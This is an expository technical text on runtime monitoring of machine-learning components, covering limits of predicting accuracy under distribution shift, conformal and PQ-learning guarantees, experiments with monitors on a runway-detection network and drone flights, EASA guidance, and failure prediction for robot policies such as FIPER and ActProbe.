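Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that it is impossible to determine a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data without assumptions about how the data has changed. Even if engineers know the original distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs perfectly, they can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new distribution only if their assumptions determine how the new inputs relate to their labels.

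Suppose a classifier diagnoses an illness whenever a scan shows a shadow. In the original 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the scans show a shadow in 80 of them and in 90 of the 900 healthy patients. The classifier is right about 890 patients (80 ill and 810 healthy), or 89 percent. Later, 450 of 1,000 new scans show a shadow, up from 170, which could have happened for several reasons.

| What has changed | Accuracy |
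|---|---|
| Half the patients are now ill, but the illness looks the same | 85% |
| Doctors refer more patients with shadows, but a shadow means the same | 75% |
| A new scanner puts false shadows on healthy patients' scans | 61% |

The increase in illness is a label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but the scans with each label look as they did before. The change in referrals is a covariate shift in the strict sense, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input doesn't. Either assumption is enough to calculate the accuracy. But the unlabelled scans don't show which one is true, and someone has to find out about the scanner in another way.

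Garg and colleagues still propose a practical method, called average thresholded confidence. If a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of validation images, the method finds the confidence level that 10 percent of those images fall below, say 0.7. If 25 percent of the new images fall below 0.7, it estimates that the classifier is wrong on 25 percent of them. Across many networks and kinds of change, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it would give the same estimate for all three clinics in the example, so it would be wrong about at least two of them.

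### Guarantees on average and for each input

Even when conditions do not change, it is hard to guarantee that a prediction is reliable for one particular input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect a drug to lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 points, and who wants such statements to be right 95 percent of the time.

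Split conformal prediction can achieve this on average, whatever the distribution and however poor the model. Suppose the doctor has a model that predicts the fall in blood pressure, and data from 99 earlier patients that were not used to build it. The doctor ranks the model's errors on those patients by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 4 points. For a new patient, the method gives the model's prediction plus or minus 4 points. The new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 95 percent chance that it is among the smallest 95.

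This guarantee holds only on average over patients. The statements could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. Patients would reasonably prefer a guarantee that holds for people of their own age, with their own symptoms and history.

A model can predict a range for each patient's outcome. No useful method can guarantee, for every data distribution, that these ranges will contain the true outcome at a stated rate for every combination of patient measurements. If the measurements vary continuously, no finite sample can rule out a sudden change in outcomes at exactly one combination. A method that must allow for this has to give ranges of infinite average length.

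Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, 95 percent for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A method can meet it by achieving 99.5 percent on average. Errors then affect at most 0.5 percent of all patients, so even if they all fell in one group containing a tenth of patients, they would affect at most 5 percent of that group. The resulting ranges are very wide, but the researchers prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of at least that size.

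More useful guarantees are possible either for a limited list of groups, such as patients within some distance of one another, or when outcomes change smoothly. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* describes work from 2025 that goes beyond the simple average, but the basic limit still applies.

### Trading rejections for certainty

A model that can abstain has a way round some of these limits. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee that allows the new inputs to come from any distribution at all. They call this PQ learning, where P is the training distribution and Q the new one. With high probability, the learner keeps

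(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted and wrong) ≤ ε

for any chosen ε, given enough data. The guarantee has three main conditions.

- The learner has a large sample of unlabelled inputs from Q, as well as labelled examples from P.
- The correct label for any given input is the same as during training.
- The true rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that also appears in the theory of novelty detection.

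Suppose the true rule labels everything inside some unknown interval positive and everything else negative, and all the training examples are negative. Any positive interval must then fit into a gap between neighbouring examples. If 200 of 1,000 new inputs fall in one gap, the learner declines to label them because all 200 could be positive. If no other gap contains more than 5 new inputs, it can label the rest negative and make at most 5 errors. Without the new inputs, the learner could not identify the gaps where labelling everything negative might cause many errors.

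The general algorithm, Rejectron, works similarly. It trains a classifier, then searches for a second one that agrees with the first on nearly all the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. The training data can't be used to tell which classifier is right on those inputs, so Rejectron rejects them. It repeats the search until it finds no other such classifier.

Rejectron can catch problems that a monitor would miss if it checked one input at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when each new scan might have looked normal to a system trained on earlier ones, but a cluster of similar scans would have been suspicious. But Rejectron needs a batch of inputs first. If it must answer at once, it can only flag the problem afterwards.

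The guarantee limits rejections of data like the training data, but not of the new data. If P and Q don't overlap at all, the learner may reject everything in Q. Rejections can also fall mostly on one group of people. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

The amount of data needed is also a problem. The sum of errors and rejections shrinks roughly as √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples, and no algorithm can do much better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sum is about 0.01 with 100,000 examples when d is 10. A modern network has a VC dimension in the millions or more, so the bound would be useless even with a million examples.

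Later researchers have looked for faster algorithms and more realistic conditions. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan let the algorithm accept or reject the whole set of new inputs. It must accept if the distribution of inputs has not changed, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have a low error on that set. One method compares simple statistics of the old and new inputs, such as the averages of their features and of products of those features, and accepts if the statistics are close.

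This is efficient for some simple rules, including small decision trees, when the training data follow a known and convenient distribution. For other rules the running time must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even though ordinary learning is much faster. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that an algorithm that judges whole sets can be turned into one that judges single inputs, and the reverse was already known.

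*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how allowing more rejections lowers the bound on errors when no available classifier fits the true rule perfectly. If the learner may reject a share η of training-like inputs, its error rate on the new inputs is at most about λ/η, where λ combines its training error with the error the best available classifier would make. If λ is 0.001, allowing 1 percent rejections gives an error bound of 10 percent, and allowing 5 percent lowers the bound to 2 percent.

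Another approach is to assume more about how the data has changed. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) describes a procedure that either certifies a limit on the error rate among accepted inputs or issues no certificate. It assumes strict covariate shift, and that no kind of input has become more than B times as common as it was in training. An input that could never have occurred in training would violate the second assumption for any B.

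### Errors that the monitor shares

A failure predictor that learns from examples also has limits to its competence. ConfidNet, for example, did well on some images and badly on others, just as classifiers do. Engineers could train another monitor to detect when the failure predictor is wrong, but then they would need to know when to trust that monitor.

An extra monitor helps only if it catches errors the others miss. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10 percent of inputs and a monitor misses one error in five, so undetected errors remain on 2 percent of inputs. A second monitor that also misses one error in five, independently of the first, would cut this to 0.4 percent. If it misses the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 2 percent.

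Monitors that use the classifier's own features are likely to share some of its mistakes. If a cat and a dog produce the same features, as they nearly did in the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a monitor that uses only those features cannot accept the cat and reject the dog.

Softmax confidence loses still more information. One network in Shin and Kim's study describes each image with 768 features and calculates its confidence, a single number, from them. For any given image, small changes to the features in 767 independent directions leave the confidence almost unchanged. CANARY uses some of the information that confidence loses. But its final score is also a single number, so it must also be almost unchanged by small changes in at least 767 directions, though not the same ones.

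Testing can remove the need to add another monitor. Gogulapati compared 315 rules for accepting answers, using labelled images kept out of training to calculate an upper limit on each rule's error rate. If engineers test a single rule and all 300 answers it accepts are right, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. If they choose that rule from 315, the limit rises to about 2.9 percent, because with so many rules there is a greater chance that one accepts only right answers by luck. The calculation doesn't depend on how the score works.

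But this limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the labelled images. Monitors for robots have a similar restriction. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) guarantees a low rate of false alarms only for successful runs in familiar conditions, and relies on experiments for the rest. When conditions change, people may have to supply new labels. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which applies selective classification to decisions made by language models, allows for a batch of labelled examples after each change, but the model will already have been answering in the new conditions by then.

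## What happens when three kinds of monitor guard a landing system?

An aircraft that uses a camera to find the runway also carries other instruments, so its monitors don't have to depend on the camera's network alone. Dario and colleagues ran three monitors, each using a different source of information, alongside a small version of YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects in images. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew any box that didn't match the runway closely enough.

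### Three monitors in a row

The monitors work in sequence, and the system uses an output only if all three accept it.

The rule check comes first and rejects the image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the approach cone in the written ODD. It can't check the ODD's other conditions, such as the absence of fog.

Next is a novelty detector, which looks at the image but not at the network. It calculates the image's brightness, its saturation (how vivid the colours are), its entropy, and its amount of edges. These four properties come from work at the German Aerospace Center that Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. Entropy measures how varied the pixels are:

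H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of pixels with brightness i, on a scale from 0 to 255. It is 0 for a blank image, 1 for an image that is half black and half white, and 8 if all 256 levels are equally common. Dario and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the training images' values for each property and cut off a small share at the extremes, such as 1 percent. The detector rejects an image if any of its four values is in a cut-off range.

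The failure predictor runs after the network. It is a box monitor like that of Henzinger and colleagues, built only from correct detections in the training images. For each runway the network detects, the monitor checks the values in the last layer before the output.

Dario and colleagues classify a monitor as a failure predictor if it uses a network's features or outputs, even if its inventors called it a novelty detector. Unusual features can come from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and such a monitor can't distinguish the two cases.

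### Gain, hazard and cost

Three measures describe how well a monitor does, each as a share of all the images in the test:

- The safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the output.
- The residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the output.
- The availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects the output.

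If a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and its monitor rejects 60 wrong answers and 60 correct ones, the safety gain is 6 percent, the residual hazard 4 percent and the availability cost 6 percent. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the classifier's error rate, while the safety gain and availability cost add up to the share of photographs the monitor rejects.

### Results on ordinary images

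The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The last column of the table, calculated from the other columns, shows the selective risk, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Rule check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
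| Novelty detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Failure predictor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Rule check and novelty detector | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Rule check and failure predictor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Novelty detector and failure predictor | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the share of images with an undetected error from 20.2 to 10.5 percent, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 percent of images. Each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors when used alone, but the failure predictor rejected fewer than half as many correct outputs as either of the others.

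Most of the fall in residual hazard comes from using the network less often. The three monitors reject 408 of every 1,000 images, including 97 of the 202 on which the network is wrong. Rejecting 408 images at random would remove about 82 of those errors. The outputs that remain are only slightly more reliable than before, with a selective risk of 17.7 percent, down from 20.2 percent.

Nearly all of that improvement comes from the failure predictor. Adding the novelty detector to the other two monitors catches another 2 percent or so of images with errors and rejects another 11 percent with correct outputs, about the same as rejecting images at random. The rule check does only a little better than chance. The network was right on 78 percent of the images outside the approach cone and 80 percent of those inside it, so the cone hardly marks a boundary of this network's competence.

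Dario and colleagues see the results as a sign that the monitors complement one another, because the gain from combining monitors is close to the sum of their separate gains. However, three monitors that rejected images independently and at random would show the same pattern. If each caught the same share of errors as its real counterpart, together they would catch about 51 percent, and the real monitors caught 48 percent. The result does suggest that the three don't all catch the same errors, as monitors can when they share a source of information.

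The novelty detector also rejected 19 percent of ordinary images. If it cut off 1 percent at each end of each property's range, it should have rejected at most 8 percent of images like those it learned from. The training images showed only 22 runways, probably too few to cover the range of colours and textures around the other 79.

### Results on corrupted images

For a second test, the researchers altered all the images with five kinds of corruption: excess brightness, out-of-focus blur, a blur like frosted glass, fog, and random noise. They applied each kind at three levels of severity. The position and attitude data stayed the same, so the rule check could not detect the corruption, and the researchers tested only the other two monitors. The table gives the results at the most severe level.

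| Corruption | Network wrong | Novelty detector rejects | Hazard left | Failure predictor rejects | Hazard left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60.5% | 100% | 0% | 30.2% | 40.1% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 0% | 28.4% | 48.6% |
| Frosted blur | 40.7% | 71.7% | 12.4% | 18.7% | 32.4% |
| Fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| Noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |

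Under the heaviest noise, the failure predictor left a residual hazard of 0.769, while the novelty detector left none because it rejected every image. This follows from its safety gain of 0.816 and availability cost of 0.184, which add up to 1. It also rejected every image in four of the other 14 conditions. Rejecting everything guarantees a residual hazard of zero, even if the monitor can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The monitor does have to detect that the whole batch of images is abnormal, and the novelty detector did this very well for most kinds of corruption.

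Whether this is useful depends on how often the network is wrong. When it is wrong on four images out of five, switching it off is clearly sensible. Under the lightest noise, however, the network was still right on 68 percent of images, and the novelty detector rejected practically all of those too. Dario and colleagues accept losing these correct outputs because such conditions should be rare. In fog, the loss matters even less than the figures suggest, because the written ODD excludes fog and the system was never supposed to provide those outputs. The rule check had no data on fog, so the novelty detector was enforcing that exclusion instead.

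The novelty detector also missed some harmful changes, because the four simple properties it measures don't capture everything that can cause the network to make errors. A moderate frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6 percent, but the detector still rejected only 19 percent of the images, the same share as without blur. Its residual hazard was 32.7 percent, practically equal to the failure predictor's.

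The failure predictor did worse than chance under heavy noise. Of every 1,000 images, it rejected 132, and the network was right on 85 of those. It rejected nearly half of the correct outputs but only 6 percent of the wrong ones, so the selective risk (the error rate among accepted outputs) rose from 82 to 89 percent.

One likely reason is that this monitor checks the features of the boxes the network draws. If the network misses the runway and draws no box, the monitor has nothing to check and presumably lets the image through. This would matter on ordinary images too. On those, the network found 78.1 percent of the runways, and 86.9 percent of its boxes were correct. These figures imply that it drew no box on at least a tenth of the images, which would be about half of its errors. Dario and colleagues mention other failure predictors that they did not test, including ones that check whether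 an object vanishes from one video frame to the next. Such a check could catch cases where the network suddenly stops detecting a runway.

Dario and colleagues give the more general explanation that the failure predictor depends on the network's internal values, so anything that disturbs the network also disturbs the predictor.

### Should monitors still target failure?

Guérin and colleagues argued that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs. All three measures in the runway experiment are based on catching errors, and a novelty detector scored best on all of them when images were badly corrupted. The experiment therefore supports judging monitors by the errors they catch, but it is evidence against the idea that the best warning of an error always comes from inside the network.

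The comparison also depends on which images the testers include. The failure predictor would look like the obvious choice if they used only ordinary images, and nearly useless if they used only corrupted ones. An average over both can also mislead. Suppose the camera is very noisy on one approach in a hundred. The residual hazard over all approaches would be 16.8 percent with the failure predictor and 15.9 percent with the novelty detector, and the failure predictor would have less than half the availability cost. But on the noisy approach, the failure predictor would accept a wrong runway position for three out of four images.

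Dario and colleagues recommend using the novelty detector first, to remove clearly abnormal images, and leaving the finer decisions to the failure predictor. This seems right, but their novelty detector was too strict for that role, since its rejections of ordinary images were little better than random. A looser threshold could well keep most of the protection against severe corruption while rejecting fewer ordinary images, though it would let through more images with mild corruption. The researchers conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

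The evidence comes from one small network and one simple monitor of each kind, all tested on synthetic images. Better monitors could change the figures a lot, but it is harder to keep a failure predictor from depending on the network it monitors.

### Flight tests with a drone

The rule check barely separated good outputs from bad ones in the runway experiment, but a similar check made a large difference in flight tests at the German Aerospace Center. Torens and colleagues were working on an air taxi that uses a camera to look for people on its landing pad and does not land if it finds any. In October 2022 they flew a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and used mannequins for the people.

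The drone's operational domain allowed heights up to 100 metres, speeds up to 15 metres per second, and camera angles up to 45 degrees from vertical. The people-detecting network's ODD was narrower, with heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and angles up to 10 degrees. The researchers based these limits on the training data and their own judgement. People look smaller from higher up, high speed can blur the image, and a tilted camera shows them from a different side. Geofences, virtual boundaries on a map, kept the drone over the airfield, where the background was fairly uniform.

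The team made twelve flights, deliberately breaking at least one limit on six of them, and labelled 587 of the 6,993 images by hand. Over all the labelled images, the network found 51 percent of the mannequins, and 74 percent of its detections were correct. For images inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87 and 96 percent.

The variables in this ODD affect the image directly. A person seen from 80 metres covers about a quarter as many pixels as from 40 metres. The test flights also went far beyond the ODD's limits, and a check of operating conditions will look more useful when the conditions outside those limits are more extreme. The runway images outside the approach cone may have been only slightly outside it. Precision and recall don't measure how many correct detections the check discarded, so the loss of availability is unknown.

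Even inside the ODD, the network missed about one mannequin in eight. Because the ODD has a lower limit of 20 metres, the network would be outside it for the last part of every landing, so the air taxi would have to determine above that height whether the pad was clear.

For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges fell to 0.01 or less, compared with at least 0.1 in the normal images. Any threshold between those values would separate the faulty images from the normal ones perfectly. The detector would have caught this fault only because someone had thought to include edges among its four properties.

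In the team's design, a safety switch treats the detections as trustworthy only if the operating conditions and the image both pass their checks. Otherwise a warning light comes on, and a counter shows the pilot how many images were rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot can always see the camera image. The monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot.

### Looking for the runway inside the network

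A failure predictor can also look for positive evidence that the network has recognised what its task requires. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 paper from Stanford University, proposes this for a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The network's median error is about 2 pixels, but a larger error can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

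The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, in these numbers, so that a combination of eight describes any patch fairly well. They then sorted the atoms into content, such as runway edges and painted markings, and style, such as the colours of a particular simulator.

The sorting relies on the training images coming from four sources that look different but all show runways. For each atom, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its activity across the sources by its average activity. An atom that is active in 10, 11, 9 and 10 percent of patches from the four sources scores 0.07, and one that is active in 38, 1, 1 and 0 percent scores 1.6. The lower-scoring half of the atoms count as content. The researchers estimate that the network relies on content atoms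 for 82 percent of its output, but that figure is weak evidence of quality because a less accurate version scored 80 percent.

The monitor rejects an image by default, and each of a selected group of atoms can only raise its estimate that the image is acceptable. With 34 atoms, 78 percent of which were content atoms, it separated images that contained the runway from images cropped to exclude all four of its corners with an AUROC of 0.96.

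In this paper, "out-of-model-scope" means that the features are missing, not that the answer is wrong. The test covered only whether a runway was present, so it is unknown whether the monitor can detect that the network has placed a runway's corners 10 pixels off. The monitor should help catch mistakes by the separate system that finds the runway and crops the image beforehand. It also seems to have a safer default than the box monitor, since it should reject an image in which the network recognises nothing.

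The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the sorting of atoms. If all four sources show clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will count as content, and the monitor may treat good weather as evidence of a runway.

### What EASA asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets several objectives for monitoring, which it describes as a first set and not as definitive guidance. Developers should design the system so that it can

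- check that its inputs are within the ODD, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution";
- check that its outputs are within the specified limits of performance;
- give a level of confidence in each output, and check that this is high enough;
- record the results of these checks.

A rule check covers the ranges in the first objective, and a novelty detector can cover the distribution. A failure predictor relates to the objectives for outputs and confidence. EASA's objectives therefore call for something like all three monitors, but they set no figures for residual hazard or lost availability. The runway system could have a monitor for each objective and still pass on an error in one out of ten ordinary images.

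The Stanford researchers believe that EASA also requires developers to monitor a network's "situation representation", which they take to mean its internal features. This looks like a generous reading. EASA uses the phrase in its guidance on teamwork between people and AI, where it means the system's picture of the situation. EASA asks developers to show through user trials that this picture matches the user's own, which they could do without examining any atoms.

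The recorded data are also useful after the landing, because EASA wants developers to look for drift, a gradual change in the inputs away from what the ODD assumed. In a September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect and manage drift and falling performance once the system is in use.

Where developers can't fully explain a network or assure its learning, EASA expects further protection. One option is to monitor the output in real time, disable the AI system when necessary, and recover with a traditional backup. EASA says this can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment, and that the protection may have to be independent of the learned component. The failure predictor's results under heavy noise are a good reason to make it independent.

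Torens and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the system may switch the component back on after a rejection. If it may not, availability could be very low. The three runway monitors accept 59 percent of ordinary images, so if their decisions on successive images were independent, the component would get through ten images without a rejection about once in 200 attempts. Successive images from a real approach look alike, so the chance would be higher in practice, but a single rejection would still be a poor reason to stop using the camera for the rest of the landing.

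## When should a learned controller hand over control?

A camera system that misses the runway in one image gets another image a fraction of a second later. If it finds the runway in that one, the error has done no harm, because the aircraft has hardly moved. The decision to hand over control therefore depends on a series of outputs and on what the machine does with them.

### From errors to failures

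Suppose a detector misses the runway in one image in ten, and the aircraft is in danger only after ten misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the runway in any given ten images would be one in ten billion, but in practice misses cluster. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that engineers train a driverless car's network on shuffled images from many trips, but on any one trip the car will probably meet only one kind of weather. If the network performs badly in that weather, it may be wrong for most of the trip, even though its average error rate is low.

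Small errors can also add up, because a controller's outputs affect its next inputs. Many robots use a policy, a learned model that turns camera images into movements, often by imitating human demonstrations. If each movement is off by 1 mm, forwards or backwards at random, the gripper is typically about 7 mm out of place after 50 movements, or 50 mm if every error is in the same direction. The camera may then show a scene unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes further errors more likely. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists compounding errors, varied surroundings and shifts in the data as the things that undermine learned policies in use.

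Sinha and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge the competence of the whole robot, not just the model. In their example of a delivery drone, failing to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar kind is unlikely to cause a collision, but failing to detect a nearby tree could. A monitor that has only the network's uncertainty about an object can't distinguish these cases, but it might if it also had the drone's speed, planned path and other sensor readings.

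A robot can also act to stay within its competence, unlike an image classifier, which can't choose its next image. For instance, a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres in conditions where it has little data. These are research proposals without experiments. Sinha and colleagues think there has been little research on combining monitors and fallbacks with guarantees for systems as complex as the drone.

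### Judging new conditions by results

One way to test the whole robot is to let it work in the new conditions and count its failures. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, classify conditions as out-of-distribution only if the robot's expected cost is higher there than in training. The cost ranges from 0 to 1. For a robot arm that picks up mugs, it is 0 if the arm lifts the mug properly and 1 if it doesn't.

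The method first calculates an upper limit on the expected cost in training conditions. This is the average cost on the training examples plus a margin, which shrinks as the examples increase and grows with how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. For an arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, the limit was 0.1, with 99 percent confidence. The robot then makes n attempts in the new conditions, and the detector raises an alarm if

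average cost > 0.1 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that bad luck in the new attempts causes a false alarm. With δ at 0.04, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, made up of 1 percent for the first limit and 4 percent for the second. For five attempts the threshold is 0.67, so at least four must fail. For three attempts it is 0.83, so all three must fail.

When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, their detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three with a real arm. They also trained a drone to fly between obstacles and compared their detector with two others based on the network's outputs, one of which used softmax confidence. In one simulated test, the layout of the obstacles was new but the drone did about as well as in training. The softmax detector raised an alarm on every set of ten courses, the other output-based detector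 on 98.6 percent of the sets, and the researchers' detector on 0.1 percent.

The new method can also detect changes that don't appear in the robot's camera images. When the researchers pointed a fan at a real drone, the drone's depth images did not show the wind, so no detector that used only the network's outputs could have detected it. The drone's performance did worsen, and the method raised an alarm at the highest fan speed. However, ten flights through narrower gaps did not give enough evidence to raise an alarm.

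Engineers can use a matching test to conclude that the robot does no worse than in training, and they can also limit how often this conclusion is wrong. When neither test supports a conclusion, the result is "unknown", which is common when the difference in cost is small. The guarantees assume that the attempts are independent samples of the new conditions. The greatest drawback is that the robot may have to fail several times before the tests give a result. That is acceptable for handling bowls but not for landing, and Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead.

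### Two warning signs in FIPER

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method meant to predict a robot's failure during a task. It is for policies that plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again. These policies are partly random, so they can produce many different plans for the same scene. FIPER needs no examples of failure, which can be dangerous to collect. It works in five steps.

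First, it scores how unfamiliar the scene is by comparing the outputs of two networks that both receive the policy's image features. One network has fixed random weights. The other is trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on scenes from successful runs. The two outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar scenes, so the distance between them serves as the novelty score.

Second, it scores how uncertain the policy is. It generates a batch of plans, from 30 to 256 in the experiments, and divides space into small cells. For each future moment, it calculates the entropy of the gripper's planned positions from the share of plans in each cell, using the same formula as for pixel brightness. It then sums these values over the whole plan to get the score. If, at one moment, 16 of 32 plans are in one cell to the left of an obstacle and 16 are in one cell to the right, the entropy is 1. If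 the 32 plans are spread over 32 cells, it is 5. The variance could be large in both cases, even though in the first the policy merely has two good options.

Third, FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so that one odd image doesn't cause an alarm. Fourth, it compares each sum with a threshold calculated from 10 to 50 successful runs. Fifth, it raises an alarm only if both sums are above their thresholds, because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can be briefly uncertain during a successful run.

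The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, and made changes, such as using different block sizes, to cause more failures. In the table, accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that FIPER flagged and the share of successful runs that it did not flag. The last column gives the average time of correct alarms as a share of the longest run allowed.

| Task | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Accuracy | Time of alarm |
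|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 75% | 43% | 66% | 0.32 |
| Stacking blocks | 84% | 38% | 73% | 0.28 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 98% | 56% | 71% | 0.32 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 100% | 30% | 85% | 0.33 |
| Pushing a chair | 100% | 7% | 96% | 0.27 |
| Average | 92% | 35% | 78% | 0.30 |

The rope task shows why a check at the start isn't enough. Twisting the rope changes how it bends, but this becomes visible only after the robot has laid down one end and the rope springs back. FIPER caught all 10 failures on this task, but there were only 20 test runs.

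FIPER's average accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 69 percent for the best of four earlier methods. But FIPER also interrupted about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. The researchers chose the window lengths and the type of threshold that did best on these same tests, so results on new tasks would probably be somewhat worse. The windows they chose were 25 and 50 steps long, so both covered the entire run in the chair task, which lasted at most 22 steps.

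Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, but their proof doesn't cover the type of threshold used for these results, which they set separately for each moment of the task. Even if only 5 percent of successful runs exceed such a threshold at any given moment, many more can exceed it at some point during the run. With 50 independent moments, 92 percent would. Neighbouring moments are far from independent, so the real figure is lower. With a threshold that the proof does cover, FIPER flagged 16 percent of successful runs but caught only 72 percent of failures, and the average alarm came later, at 0.47 of the length of the longest run instead of 0.30.

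### Planned movements alone

FIPER's novelty score requires a separately trained network, and its entropy score requires many plans for every scene. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the plans that the policy already produces. One signal is how much each new plan differs from the previous one where they overlap. If a robot plans eight movements and carries out four before planning again, both plans cover the next four movements, and ActProbe calculates the mean squared difference between the two versions of those four. The other signal is the overall size of the planned movements, since large corrections often come before a failure.

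A small network with a memory of earlier steps estimates the probability of failure from the two signals and a description of the task. Unlike FIPER, it learns from labelled failures as well as successes, with 50 runs per task in the main tests.

Huang and colleagues measured how well ActProbe separated failures from successes using only the first quarter of each run. On tasks left out of its training, its AUROC averaged 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the strongest competing method overall, which uses the policy's internal features. On the one benchmark where the researchers ran their own version of FIPER, ActProbe's AUROC on new tasks was only slightly higher than FIPER's, at 0.72 compared with 0.71.

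Huang and colleagues then moved ActProbe, without further training, from a simulated arm to a real humanoid robot that had to pick up a pear and a milk carton. They counted a trial as correct if ActProbe raised an alarm on a failure or stayed silent on a success. It was correct in 11 of 24 trials, while tossing a coin would give 12 on average. Two other detectors were correct in 5 and 1. The signals clearly contain information about failure in simulation, but the robot trials are poor evidence that a detector trained in simulation can be used to decide when a real robot should stop.

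### How many alarms are real?

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, falls as errors become rarer, so even an accurate monitor of a good controller can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one output in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 90 percent of wrong outputs and 1 percent of correct ones. In a million outputs, it flags 900 of the 1,000 wrong ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 correct ones, so only about 8 percent of its alarms are real. If the controller produces ten outputs a second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every ten seconds.

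For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to 0.09 percent. Waiting for three flags in a row would achieve this if false flags were independent, because three correct outputs in a row would all be flagged only once in a million times. But the monitor would detect an error lasting three outputs only 73 percent of the time, and the alarm would come two outputs later. If a lasting condition such as unusual lighting causes the false flags, they come in runs and waiting helps much less.

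If a robot would fail in 5 out of 100 runs and FIPER performs as it did on average in the tests, FIPER will interrupt about 38 of the runs. Fewer than 5 of those would have failed.

People may stop using a system with too many false alarms. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over from the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) reports one pilot's view that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The priorities are reversed for lift doors, because a door that reopens for no reason is a minor inconvenience, while a door that closes on someone can injure them.

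### Time to act

An alarm is useful only while the fallback can still work. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take a second to respond, it needs 60 metres, so even a correct alarm raised 50 metres from an obstacle would come too late.

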